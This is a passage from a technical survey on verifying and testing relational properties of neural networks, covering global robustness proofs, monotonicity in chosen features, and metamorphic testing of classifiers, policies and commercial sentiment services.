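Many verifiers compute, layer by layer, a range that certainly contains each neuron's value, then check whether the final range meets the requirement. This avoids going through combinations of on and off states. The method is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, but it can fail to prove something true because the ranges include values that the network never produces.

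For relations between runs, this looseness can ruin the proof. In 2026 Athavale and colleagues illustrated it with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden ReLU units and the output

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the verifier can represent it exactly. The difference t = x₁ − x₂ runs from −1 to 1, so its ReLU may be on or off. The verifier works with zonotopes, which describe each value as a fixed centre plus multiples of unknowns that range from −1 to 1. Zonotopes cannot represent the bend in a ReLU, so the verifier replaces ReLU(t) with the sloping band t/2 + s, where s is an unknown amount between 0 and 1.

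Now run two copies on the same input. Their outputs are identical, so the true difference is 0. But each copy has its own unknown, s and s′, and nothing in the description links them. Subtracting one output from the other cancels every other term and leaves s − s′, which can be anything from −1 to 1. (A band half as wide would still contain the ReLU, but would only halve the error.)

The remedy is to bound the difference between the copies as well as the values in each copy. The difference is 0 at the inputs. A weighted sum applies the same weights to the differences as to the values, and the constant terms cancel. If a unit receives a in one copy and b in the other, then ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) lies between 0 and a − b. So a difference of 0 stays 0 through every layer, and the verifier obtains the exact answer.

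### Two inputs at most ε apart

Earlier researchers used this technique to compare two networks on the same input, such as a network before and after some of its weights were removed. To check robustness, we compare one network on two inputs, which makes the starting point harder to describe. Suppose the inputs x and y lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. The table shows three encodings of this relation that Athavale and colleagues reject and the one they adopt, where a, b and c are independent unknowns between −1 and 1.

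| The two inputs | Difference x − y | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| x = y = 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.1b | the inputs are always identical, so a proof would miss x = 0, y = 0.1 |
| x = 0.5 + 0.5a, y = 0.5 + 0.5b | 0.5a − 0.5b | ranges from −1 to 1, ten times too wide |
| x = 0.5 + 0.5a, y = 0.5 + 0.5a + 0.1b | −0.1b | y ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, outside the domain |
| x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b, y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c | 0.05b − 0.05c | none |

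In the last row, 0.5 + 0.45a is a shared point between 0.05 and 0.95, and each input can move up to 0.05 away from it independently. Both inputs therefore stay between 0 and 1 and are never more than 0.1 apart. The researchers used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that every permitted pair also arises this way.

After the last layer, the verifier checks, for each pair of different classes, whether the bounds allow the network to confidently assign one class to x and the other to y. If the bounds rule this out for every pair, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier looks for a candidate pair of inputs that violates the property and runs the network on both to check. If the violation is not real, the verifier splits the problem in two and computes tighter bounds for each half.

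Splitting the input range can separate the two inputs in a pair. If the verifier examined inputs from 0 to 0.5 and inputs from 0.5 to 1 separately, it would miss the pair 0.48 and 0.52. Athavale and colleagues instead split the range of an unknown, a. When a is between −1 and 0, the inputs range from 0 to 0.55, and when a is between 0 and 1, they range from 0.45 to 1. These ranges overlap, so every close pair falls into at least one of them.

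### Proofs for four small networks

The 2024 study by Athavale and colleagues used plain self-composition, without tracking differences between the two runs. It covered four networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on public datasets on credit risk (German Credit), income (Adult), repeat offending (COMPAS) and law students (Law School). It checked the one-sided condition that no small input change may alter a confident answer. For German Credit, Marabou found violations at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved the condition above 0.75, for input distances from 0.001 to 1. For the other three networks, it proved the condition at thresholds above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less.

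These proofs would mean little if the networks nearly always gave the same answer, and their accuracies suggest they might. In the German Credit data, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so a model that always answers "good" is right 70 per cent of the time, and the network was right 71 per cent of the time. In the Adult data, about 76 per cent of people earn no more than 50,000 dollars, and the network for that data was 77 per cent accurate.

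The researchers also conclude that the German Credit network is robust for all input distances at a confidence of 0.75. If so, an applicant whose answer has a confidence above 0.75 must get the same class as everyone with the same categorical entries, however large a loan the others want. The guarantee therefore holds vacuously for any combination of categorical entries where the class depends on the numerical entries, because no answer there can have a confidence above 0.75.

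The study also tested fairness, with an input relation that changes a sensitive attribute and keeps the other entries close. For ethnicity in the COMPAS network, Marabou found a violation at a threshold of 0.99 in 26 seconds, but needed 171 minutes to prove the property at 0.999. Part of the range remained undecided, because Marabou cannot represent the softmax layer exactly and the study used an approximation. Its error, apart from a small rounding term, can reach

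(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)²

for n classes. That is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three and a third for five. When the researchers ran the COMPAS network on the violation, its true confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, with no verdict in between.

### Larger networks and their timeouts

Athavale and colleagues built difference tracking into a tool called TwoSafe and compared it with the 2024 method, on a machine with 32 GB of memory and a limit of two hours per problem. The networks classify particles at CERN, issue collision-avoidance advice to aircraft, and recognise a person's activity from the sensors of a wearable device. These are TwoSafe's results for an input distance of 0.001:

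| Network | Threshold κ | One-sided condition | Two-sided condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles (80 ReLU units, 16 inputs) | 0.7 | timeout | timeout |
| | 0.8 | timeout | proof in 58 s |
| | 0.9 | proof in 0.7 s | proof in 38 s |
| Aircraft (300 ReLU units, 5 inputs) | 0.6 | timeout | proof in 6,914 s |
| | 0.7 | proof in 6,742 s | proof in 6,355 s |
| | 0.99 | proof in 182 s | proof in 146 s |
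| Activity (500 ReLU units, 561 inputs) | 0.6 | proof in 1.4 s | proof in 11 s |

The 2024 method produced no proofs on these three networks. It reported violations on the particle network at every threshold up to 0.9, and on the aircraft network for the two-sided condition at 0.6 and 0.7. Where TwoSafe had found a proof, the researchers inspected the reported violation by hand and found it spurious. They attribute the spurious violations to the softmax approximation, which is coarse for networks with five classes. In the remaining cases the 2024 method timed out or, on the activity network, ran out of memory.

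The number of units is a poor predictor of how hard a proof is here. For the largest network, TwoSafe proved both conditions at every threshold tried, from 0.6 to 0.99, in under 13 seconds each and without splitting the problem. That network was trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that pushes many of them to zero and tends to make verification easier. The aircraft network has fewer units, but they are in six successive layers, and the two-sided proof at a threshold of 0.6 took 168,798 splits.

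At the larger input distance of 0.01, or 1/200 of each sensor's range, TwoSafe proved the one-sided condition for the activity network only at a threshold of 0.99. At a threshold of 0.6, it ran out of memory on the one-sided condition but found a violation of the two-sided condition in 11 seconds. The one-sided condition implies the two-sided one, so this violation shows that both fail at 0.6.

The proofs for the aircraft network are also "global" only within a chosen box. They cover all pairs of inputs in that box, but three of the five input variables vary by only 0.05 to 0.08 there, on a scale from −1 to 1. These proofs took the most computation in the study, and they may be vacuous because the network may give no confident answers.

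### Splitting on the difference

Another line of work also tracks differences but chooses where to split in a different way. In 2024, Debangshu Banerjee, Changming Xu and Gagandeep Singh presented RaVeN, a tool that computes bounds for the difference at each neuron but does not refine them if they are too loose. Later that year, Tarun Suresh, Banerjee and Singh presented RABBit, which adds branch and bound. When RABBit cannot settle a problem, it splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each. It tries to prove that no single change, applied to every image in a fixed set, makes the network misclassify them all. Showing a violation takes one run per image, so k is the number of images in the set.

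RABBit splits on whether one unit in one copy is on or off. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead splits on which copy's unit receives the larger value. Suppose the difference d between the two values entering a pair of units lies between −1 and 1. The difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and d, but a verifier that uses only one straight line above and one below must allow any value from (d − 1)/2 to (d + 1)/2. At d = 0, that range is −0.5 to 0.5, although the only possible value is 0. If the verifier treats d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0 as separate cases, it can use the exact limits, 0 and d, in each.

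This approach is incomplete, because fixing which copy has the larger value at each unit still leaves a range of possible values. Fixing whether each unit is on or off would let a verifier compute the network exactly. Fukuda and colleagues accept that their tool, SABRE, may never settle some problems, in return for faster progress on others.

SABRE was tested on 817 problems, with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons and time limits from seven minutes to two hours. The requirement limited how far a score may move between nearby inputs. RaVeN alone settled 115 problems, and SABRE settled another 204. Two versions that split on individual units settled 93 and 98 more than RaVeN alone. SABRE left 498 of the 817 problems, or 61 per cent, unsettled.

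On the network for CIFAR, a dataset of small colour photographs, however, SABRE did worse than the versions that split on individual units. It settled 23 problems beyond those RaVeN settled, while the other versions settled 28 and 31. The gap came from the smallest input distance, 1/256 of the pixel range, where SABRE settled 5 and each of the others 16. At 3/256, SABRE settled 8 and the others 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues explain that when the inputs are very close, the differences inside the network are already small, so splitting on them helps little.

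The figure of 9,518 neurons makes these proofs seem broader than they are. For the image networks, they cover only a box around one chosen image, in which each pixel can change by at most 12/256 of its range. The verifier compared all pairs inside that box, which is more than local robustness requires, but the result does not apply to images outside it. TwoSafe's proofs for the 500-unit activity network cover the whole range of every sensor.

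### The distance to language models

Local robustness is still easier to prove at scale. According to Athavale and colleagues, local robustness tools handle networks with thousands of neurons, while earlier tools for confidence-based global robustness could handle only tens. An annual verification competition also has standard test problems for local robustness. There are none for global robustness, so results from different global verifiers are hard to compare.

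Language models are far beyond either scale. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and 36,864 units in its feed-forward layers alone, over 70 times as many as TwoSafe's largest network. It represents each token by 768 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens has 76,800 inputs instead of 561. GPT-3 has over a thousand times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2, and none of the verifiers discussed here has proved anything about even the smaller model.

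Faster versions of these tools would still not be enough for language models. The tools handle networks made of weighted sums and ReLU units, with at most one softmax at the end. A language model applies softmax inside every layer and multiplies computed values together, so it needs different bounds. It also runs again for every token of its answer, so a proof about a whole answer must follow a long chain of runs in each copy.

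R is also an obstacle, because every proof above starts from a box of numbers and a maximum distance, and the wordings of a question do not form a box. One can replace the wordings with small regions around the numerical representations of words, but this changes the requirement.

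## Monotonicity in chosen features

The fields of a loan application have names, and their values have an obvious order, so engineers can compare two applications field by field without measuring a distance or judging whether two wordings mean the same thing. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), regulation in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support requires that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises.

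Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, define monotonicity in a single feature j as follows:

for all x, x′: if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i ≠ j, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

If the score should fall as the feature rises, the last inequality is reversed. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, extend the definition to a set α of chosen features:

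for all x, x′: if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ for every j in α, and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i outside α, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

If the domain contains every combination of feature values, the second definition is equivalent to monotonicity in each chosen feature separately, because raising those features one at a time leads from x to x′.

Varying one feature at a time around a single person is a much weaker check. Suppose a model that predicts reoffending gives a score of 5 to someone with two adult and two juvenile convictions. Removing one conviction of either kind lowers the score to 4, so the score appears to rise with each feature. But removing one of each raises it to 6. The check misses that adding a second adult conviction to someone with one conviction of each kind lowers the score from 6 to 4. Liu and colleagues found a similar case in a network trained on the COMPAS data, where plots of each feature looked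 correct but lowering several features together raised the score.

### Why the other features must be equal

Boetius and Leue's printed definition of monotonicity places no condition on the other features, which is the same gap as in their encoding.

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, uses a more general rule that makes the consequence easy to see:

for all x, y: if Ax ≤ Ay, then f(x) ≤ f(y).

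Each row of the matrix A gives a weighted sum of the features, and the rule compares x and y when none of these sums is lower for y. If all the sums are equal, the rule compares the two inputs in both directions, so the score can depend only on these sums.

If A has a single row that picks out income, the score can depend only on income. To let debt affect the score too, A needs one row for debt and another for minus debt, so that the rule applies only to pairs of applications with equal debts. Wurm's 2026 paper describes ordinary monotonicity as the case in which A selects a single coordinate. That description omits the extra rows, although the paper's definition of monotonicity does hold the other features fixed.

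### One run or two

The smallest k for monotonicity depends on what a run records. Take a model with one input and the score

s(x) = 2x − 3·max(0, x − 3).

The score is 6 at x = 3 and 5 at x = 4. If a run records only the input and the score, showing the violation requires both runs, as with the rule about rising income.

Suppose a run also records the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each feature rises. At x = 4 the slope is −1. Any model with that slope at x = 4 gives a lower score to inputs slightly above 4, so this one run is enough to show that the model is not monotone. Monotonicity is therefore a 1-safety property when runs record gradients.

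The gradient condition works for ReLU networks because their scores are continuous and consist of linear pieces, so a score can fall only if some piece slopes downwards. It fails for decision trees because their scores are flat except where they jump, so the slope is zero wherever it exists, even if every jump is downwards. The condition can also be too strict for features that take only whole numbers. If a score dips between 3.2 and 3.4 convictions and recovers before 4, the negative slope counts as a violation even though nobody can have a fractional number of convictions.

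Liu and colleagues verify monotonicity using the gradient, which requires one copy of the network instead of the two needed for self-composition. They search for the smallest slope in any chosen feature at any input. If that slope is zero or more, the network is monotonic in those features. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the slope in each feature is the sum of fixed contributions from the units that are on.

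The example above is such a network for x between 0 and 10, since s(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 3). Its slope is 2z₁ − 3z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are each 1 if their unit is on and 0 if it is off. Choosing z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1 would give −3, but no input turns on the second unit without the first. The search therefore needs constraints that limit z₁ and z₂ to combinations some x produces, and the smallest slope is then −1. This search is a mixed integer linear program, for which fast commercial solvers exist. With 100 hidden units, verification took less than four seconds on a 48-core machine.

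According to Liu and colleagues, exact solutions become impractical at around a thousand binary variables. A solver that stops early still gives a lower bound on the slope, which proves monotonicity if it is zero or more and is inconclusive if it is negative.

They split deeper networks into two-layer blocks and verify each block separately. If every block is monotonic, so is the whole network. The converse fails, because two blocks that each reverse the order can preserve it when combined. To avoid such cases, they train every block to be monotonic.

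### Designs that guarantee monotonicity

The simplest way to guarantee monotonicity is to forbid negative weights. Raising an input then never lowers a weighted sum, and ReLU preserves this because it is non-decreasing. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) does this by resetting negative weights during training. Another method trains unconstrained weights but uses their absolute values in the network. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) gives a version of this method in which each feature can have its own direction. In the first layer, weights are made positive for features that should raise the output, negative for features that should lower it, and left free for all other features. Later layers use only non-negative weights.

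With ordinary ReLU units, these networks can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. A ReLU is convex, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights or applying another ReLU preserves convexity. Convexity is a poor fit for many scores. If a lender's score is convex in income, an increase in income from 200,000 to 210,000 must raise the score by at least as much as an increase from 20,000 to 30,000, but most lenders would expect it to raise the score by less. The score is also convex in the features with free weights.

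A score that rises and then levels off needs a downward bend, such as

min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The two negative weights on the right-hand side, one on x and one on the output of the ReLU, cancel out. A network can therefore be monotonic even if many of its weights are negative. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) builds a general design on this cancellation. A four-layer ReLU network with only non-positive weights can approximate any monotonic function as closely as desired. The same is true with non-negative weights if the layers alternate between ReLU(x) and its concave mirror image, min(0, x).

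Two older designs also avoid the restriction to convex functions. A min-max network computes several linear functions with non-negative weights, then takes minima and maxima of groups of them. Both operations preserve monotonicity, and the minimum of linear functions is concave, so the network can represent non-convex functions. A lattice stores a score for each point of a grid and interpolates between the scores. It is monotonic in a chosen feature if the stored scores never decrease along that feature. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of features, so deep lattice networks combine many small lattices.

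Liu and colleagues compared these designs with their own method, which starts from an unrestricted network. During training, they penalise negative slopes at 1,024 random inputs per step. They then run the verifier, and if it cannot prove monotonicity, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again. XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, also has a monotonic mode.

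| Monotonic model | Reoffending (COMPAS), accuracy | Loan default, accuracy | Blog comments, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | 67.3% | 65.1% | 0.168 |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 0.163 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 0.161 |
| XGBoost | 68.5% | 63.7% | 0.176 |
| Penalty and verification | 68.8% | 65.2% | 0.158 |

Combining a penalty with verification did best on all three datasets, but its lead on loan defaults was only 0.1 percentage points, about the variation between training runs. The resulting networks used negative weights. In one of them, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotonic feature to the output had a negative product of weights, so checking the signs of the weights would not have proved the network monotonic.

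On a fourth dataset, of chest X-rays, the method reached 66.3 per cent and the best rival 65.4, but Liu and colleagues also retrained the network that extracts features from the images, whereas XGBoost and the lattice models had to use fixed features. With the extractor fixed, their method reached 62.3 per cent, lower than every rival. Every model in these comparisons is monotonic, so the figures show which design works best but not how much accuracy a model loses by being monotonic.

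Monotonicity makes other properties easier to verify. If a score is monotonic in every feature, its lowest and highest values over a box of inputs occur at two opposite corners. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) explains that two ordinary runs of the network, one at each corner, then give the exact range. Those two runs are enough to check local robustness in the L∞ distance.

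### Repairing violations during training

Chen and colleagues start with an accurate classifier and remove its violations one by one. Their classifier is a list of rules, each of which adds a number to the score if its conditions hold. In one example, the classifier detects web pages that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such pages often run several background processes, called web workers, so adding workers should never make a page look less suspicious.

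1. A verifier searches for two pages that violate this requirement. It finds that, for pages using WebAssembly (a format for fast code), one worker gives a higher score than three.
2. The training program adds up the rules that apply to each page, giving totals of R₁ for one worker and R₂ for three, and adds the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂. This constraint also covers all other pairs of pages to which the same rules apply.
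3. The program retrains the classifier under all the constraints collected so far, and the verifier searches again.

Once the verifier finds no more violations, the program adds another decision tree to improve accuracy and repeats the process. If the constraints contradict each other, the program reports failure.

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also measured models without any constraint. These are their results for detecting spam accounts on Twitter:

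| Model | Spam accounts detected | Genuine accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| XGBoost, monotonic | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Rule list, monotonic | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Neural network, unconstrained | 86.4% | 2.5% |
| Neural network, non-negative weights | 78.3% | 2.5% |
| Linear model, non-negative weights | 70.1% | 2.4% |

The loss in performance depends far more on the model's design than on monotonicity itself. Enforcing monotonicity lowered the detection rate by 0.3 percentage points for XGBoost and 8.1 for the neural network. On a dataset of spam links, monotonic XGBoost was slightly more accurate than the unconstrained version, at 98.8 against 98.7 per cent. The repair method did worse than monotonic XGBoost on spam accounts, and its median training time there was 29 hours, against one minute for unconstrained XGBoost. However, it can also enforce other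 relations. A rule list that satisfied five requirements, including monotonicity, detected 81.6 per cent of spam accounts and flagged 2.4 per cent of genuine ones.

Chen and colleagues chose some directions to make evasion expensive rather than to describe what spam looks like. They required the spam score to rise with the length of the account name, because short names cost more. On an underground forum, accounts with names of at most four characters sold for 1,598 dollars on average, and accounts with longer names for 298. A spammer who wants to lower the score this way has to pay for a shorter name. The requirement can therefore be reasonable even if long names are no more common among spammers than among other users.

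*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) is designed to make verification easy however large the network is. A large network computes intermediate values, and two small models compute a lower and an upper limit for each value. The system moves any value outside its limits to the nearest limit, and a linear layer then turns the values into a score. The verifier ignores the large network and assumes the values could be anything within the limits. Training first fits all the parts to the data, then adds a penalty for violations that the verifier finds, and finally adjusts the small models and the linear layer until no violation remains. This produced a proof of monotonicity on each of nine synthetic tasks with a single input.

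For monotonicity, however, such a proof leaves the large network with no influence on the score. The verifier chooses the intermediate values for the two inputs independently, even when the inputs are identical. Suppose there is one intermediate value, which is also the score, and its limits for an income of 40,000 are 0.4 and 0.6. The verifier can compare this income with itself, choose 0.6 for one copy and 0.4 for the other, and report a fall. To rule this out at every income, training has to make the two limits equal, and then the small models alone determine the score. The cause is the same as when a verifier bounds two copies of a network separately. Robustness requirements that allow the score to change by some fixed amount avoid this problem because they let the limits differ.

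### The difficulty of checking

Wurm's two papers show that checking monotonicity in ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, like certifying robustness. A violation is therefore quick to confirm once found, but no algorithm can decide every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The 2026 proof turns a hard problem in logic, whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a given formula, into a question about monotonicity. From the formula, Wurm builds a ReLU network g whose output is 0 for every input if no assignment satisfies the formula, and reaches 1 for some input otherwise. A larger network takes an additional input t between 0 and 1 and outputs

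ReLU(g(z) − t).

If g is always 0, the output is also always 0 and so is monotonic in t. If g(z) = 1 for some z, raising t from 0 to 1 with that z lowers the output from 1 to 0. An efficient method that could always check monotonicity would therefore also give an efficient way to solve the problem in logic.

Liu and colleagues called monotonicity a greater challenge than robustness around one input, because it concerns the whole domain. That can be true in practice, since the complexity class describes how difficulty grows in the worst case and does not predict the time for a particular network. For networks with smooth sigmoid units, Wurm shows that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether polynomial conditions hold for all real numbers, which is probably harder still. Wurm considers it reasonable to respond with designs that guarantee monotonicity and so need no check.

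### Pairs that describe nobody

The formula must hold all other features equal, but this can produce comparisons that make no sense. Liu and colleagues require the reoffending score to rise with the number of adult convictions, and their verifier checks every combination of values within the features' ranges. If age is one of the features, these combinations include an 18-year-old with dozens of adult convictions. A network can fail the check because of a pair of such inputs even if it scores every real person as intended, and training it to pass may reduce its accuracy on real people.

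The formula also leaves out comparisons that people care about, as with the applicant who changed employers for better pay. The score 2 × convictions − 0.5 × age is monotonic in convictions, but a person who gains one conviction in five years ends up with a lower score, because the conviction adds 2 and the five years subtract 2.5.

Some features can even be computed from others. Chen and colleagues require the spam score to fall as an account gets older, and their features also include the total number of tweets and the number per day. If the daily number is the total divided by the account's age, an account that has tweeted cannot grow older while both numbers stay the same, so the requirement holds vacuously for real accounts that have tweeted. The remedy is to state monotonicity for the account's age and total number of tweets, and to recompute the daily number for each input. No such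 formula relates a person's age and convictions, so someone has to decide which changes in a person's life the requirement should cover.

Restricting the domain to realistic inputs removes the impossible pairs, but monotonicity in each feature may no longer imply monotonicity in several features together. If two features always rise together in the remaining inputs, no pair differs in only one of them. A model is then vacuously monotonic in each feature, even if its score falls whenever both rise. Engineers who restrict the domain therefore need the definition for several features.

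### A rise and then a fall

Experts sometimes expect a score to rise and then fall. The benefit of a drug may increase with the dose up to a point and then decrease. Suppose the true benefit at dose x, for doses from 0 to 2, is 1 − |x − 1|, which rises from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0. If all doses are equally common, the non-decreasing function with the smallest mean squared error rises to about 0.59 and stays there. It underestimates the benefit of the best dose and predicts a benefit of 0.59 for the largest dose, which has none.

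The SMiLE experiments forced monotonicity on nine tasks whose data followed the curve x + α·sin(ωx). The curve falls in places if α·ω is greater than 1, which was true of eight tasks, and it never falls in the ninth. The method found a monotonic model for every task, but a proof that the model is monotonic isn't evidence that the data is monotonic.

A model for such data can instead be the difference of two monotonic networks, the design that Fingerhut and colleagues propose. The benefit curve above is min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0), and neither part ever decreases. Evaluating each part at the two ends of the domain bounds the benefit between −1 and 1, while its true range is 0 to 1. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that no other split into two nondecreasing parts gives narrower bounds, because the width of the bounds cannot be less than the curve's total rise plus its total fall. This design allows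 a rise followed by a fall but does not require that shape, so the model could also rise and fall many times.

If experts know the dose p at which the benefit peaks, they can state two ordinary requirements, that the score never falls below p and never rises above it. If p is unknown or differs between patients, the requirement becomes

for all doses a < b < c, with all other features equal: f(b) ≥ min(f(a), f(c)).

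This property forbids any dose from scoring lower than both a smaller and a larger dose. Its smallest k is 3, because any two runs could come from a curve that only rises or only falls, and both kinds of curve are allowed. A model whose score rises up to the largest dose therefore satisfies the property, so experts who are sure that the benefit eventually falls must require that separately.

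## Testing relations by changing the input

Engineers can test a relation by running the model, without the weights or control over the design that they would need to prove the relation or build it in. They can therefore test language models and commercial services whose weights are secret. The usual method is metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the outputs are related as expected.

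### Testing without a known answer

An ordinary software test compares a program's output with the correct one. Testers call whatever supplies the correct output an oracle, and many programs have none. For example, nobody may know how many customers match a complicated database query, but the query must never return fewer of them when one of its conditions is loosened. In a 1998 technical report, republished as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), Tsong Yueh Chen, S. C. Cheung and Siu-Ming Yiu proposed checking such relations by building new tests from ones that a program had apparently passed.

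The same problem affects most learned models. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. It should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. If the labels differ, at least one is wrong, although the test does not show which. A classifier that labels both sentences negative still passes the test, even though both labels are wrong.

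*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) defines a metamorphic relation as a relation between inputs that implies a relation between outputs. This is the general form of a k-safety property. Zheng and colleagues also require every correct system to satisfy the relation. Without this requirement, a violation does not show that the model has made a mistake.

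In his thesis, *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, Enişer (2025) tests models that translate programs from one language into another. One of his rules adds a harmless "if" statement to a Java program and requires the Python translation to keep the same number of loops. But a translator could correctly write the same computation once with a loop and once without, so a violation of this rule suggests a bug but doesn't prove one.

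### A specification in NOMOS

Christakis and colleagues wrote their specifications in a language they call NOMOS, Greek for "law". A specification consists of a precondition on the inputs, Python code that runs the model, and a postcondition on the outputs. One of them concerns a model trained on the COMPAS data, which rates a person's risk of reoffending as 0 (low), 1 (medium) or 2 (high). It requires that more felonies never lower the rating, and the tool tests it as follows:

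1. It picks a person x1 at random from the test data, say someone with 3 felonies.
2. It makes a copy, x2, and adds a random whole number from 1 to 10 to the copy's felonies. If it adds 4, x2 has 7 felonies and otherwise matches x1.
3. It checks the precondition that x2 has at most 20 felonies. If this fails, it discards the pair and starts again.
4. It runs the model on both people and stores the ratings as d1 and d2.
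5. It checks the postcondition, `d1 <= d2`. If x1 gets a 2 and x2 gets a 1, it records a violation.

The first three steps produce pairs that meet the input relation, and the postcondition is the output relation.

### Violations in every domain

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* reports results for 32 properties. The tool ran 5,000 tests per property and repeated this ten times with different random choices. The last column below gives the average number of distinct violations, summed over the properties in each row.

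| Task | Model | Properties | Violated | Distinct violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | neural network | 12 | 7 | 960.0 |
| | decision tree | 12 | 6 | 294.8 |
| Credit risk (German Credit) | neural network | 10 | 6 | 295.2 |
| | decision tree | 10 | 6 | 286.9 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | neural network | 1 | 1 | 15.6 |
| Spoken commands | neural network | 1 | 1 | 14.2 |
| Hotel reviews | neural network | 4 | 4 | 3,288.0 |
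| Lunar lander | learned policy | 2 | 2 | 3,459.0 |
| Two-legged walking robot | learned policy | 2 | 2 | 443.5 |

Most properties of the tabular models are monotonicity requirements, but the other properties, including the rule for digits, are not. The digit rule requires that if the network classifies a blurred image correctly, it also classifies the original correctly. This is not monotonicity in any feature, because the network's input is a list of pixels with no entry for blur. Blurring changes most of the pixels at once, making some lighter and others darker. Checking the rule also requires the correct label, which the tool takes from the dataset.

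Each hotel review lists what the guest liked and disliked in separate sections. To test one property, the tool appends the complaints from a second review to those in the first and checks that the network does not rate the result as more positive than the first review. It found about 795 distinct violations in 5,000 tests.

### Why paired games share a random seed

In the moon-landing game, no policy could land from some positions, so a crash does not always mean the policy is flawed. Enişer points out that deciding whether a crash was avoidable would normally require the best possible policy, which takes a lot of computation to find. Comparing two positions avoids that computation. If the policy lands from one position but crashes when the ground is lower, which gives it more time, the crash was avoidable.

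The lander's engines fire with some randomness, so the policy may win the harder game through luck. Suppose the policy lands 80 per cent of the time from either position. If a tester played ten games from each with independent random numbers, the harder position would come out ahead in about 39 per cent of tests, all of them false alarms. The tester therefore uses the same random seed for both games in each pair, one from each position. The seed also lets anyone replay a violation.

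Each test plays twenty games, so Christakis and colleagues call the requirement 20-safety, but a violation can be certain before all the games are over. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents LAZ, an extension of the tool that skips runs whose outputs can no longer change the verdict. In the paper's example, the policy has won six of eight games from the harder position and two of seven from the easier one. With three games left from the easier position, it can win at most five there, fewer than the six it has already won from the harder one. The test has therefore found a violation, and LAZ skips the remaining five games.

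Six landings from the harder position and five crashes from the easier one would have been enough to prove a violation. In general, any eleven games that are either landings from the harder position or crashes from the easier one prove a violation, while with only ten, the remaining games could still produce a tie. If the ten seeds all differ, the smallest k is therefore 11, although it is still correct to call the property 20-safety.

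LAZ found as many violations as the original tool, with a median speed-up of 33 per cent. The saving was largest for the digits, where LAZ skipped 47 per cent of the runs. If the network classifies the original image correctly, the rule holds however it classifies the blurred one. The network is right 98 per cent of the time, so the second run is rarely necessary. Skipping it saves money for testers who pay for each call to a commercial model.

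### Training on the violations

Christakis and colleagues also studied whether violations could help train a better lander. Their modified training program tested the policy at regular intervals and collected the starting positions that led to violations. It then started some practice games from these positions, more often as training went on.

They trained ten policies this way and ten in the usual way, saving versions throughout. The versions with the fewest violations from each run averaged 16.7 violations with ordinary training and 10.9 with modified training. The modified training didn't make the policies worse at landing. When they instead picked the version with the highest game score from each run, the modified training scored higher in nine of ten comparisons. The study was small and covered only one game. Even the best policy had two violations, so none of the twenty was shown to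 satisfy the requirement.

### Invariance and directional tests for language

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to many language researchers with a tool called CheckList. Its invariance tests change the input in a way that should not affect the output, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline. Its directional tests make a change that should not move the output in the wrong direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

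The tests covered commercial sentiment services as they stood in late 2019. Swapping place names changed the prediction in 20.8 per cent of tests for Google's service, 14.8 per cent for Amazon's and 7.0 per cent for Microsoft's. Adding a negative phrase made the score more positive by over 0.1 in 34.6, 5.0 and 0.8 per cent of tests for the same services respectively. The 0.1 margin excludes trivial changes, but it also weakens the requirement. Ten negative phrases added one after another could each raise the score by 0.09, a total of 0.9, and every step would pass.

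### A requirement without exceptions and a measured rate

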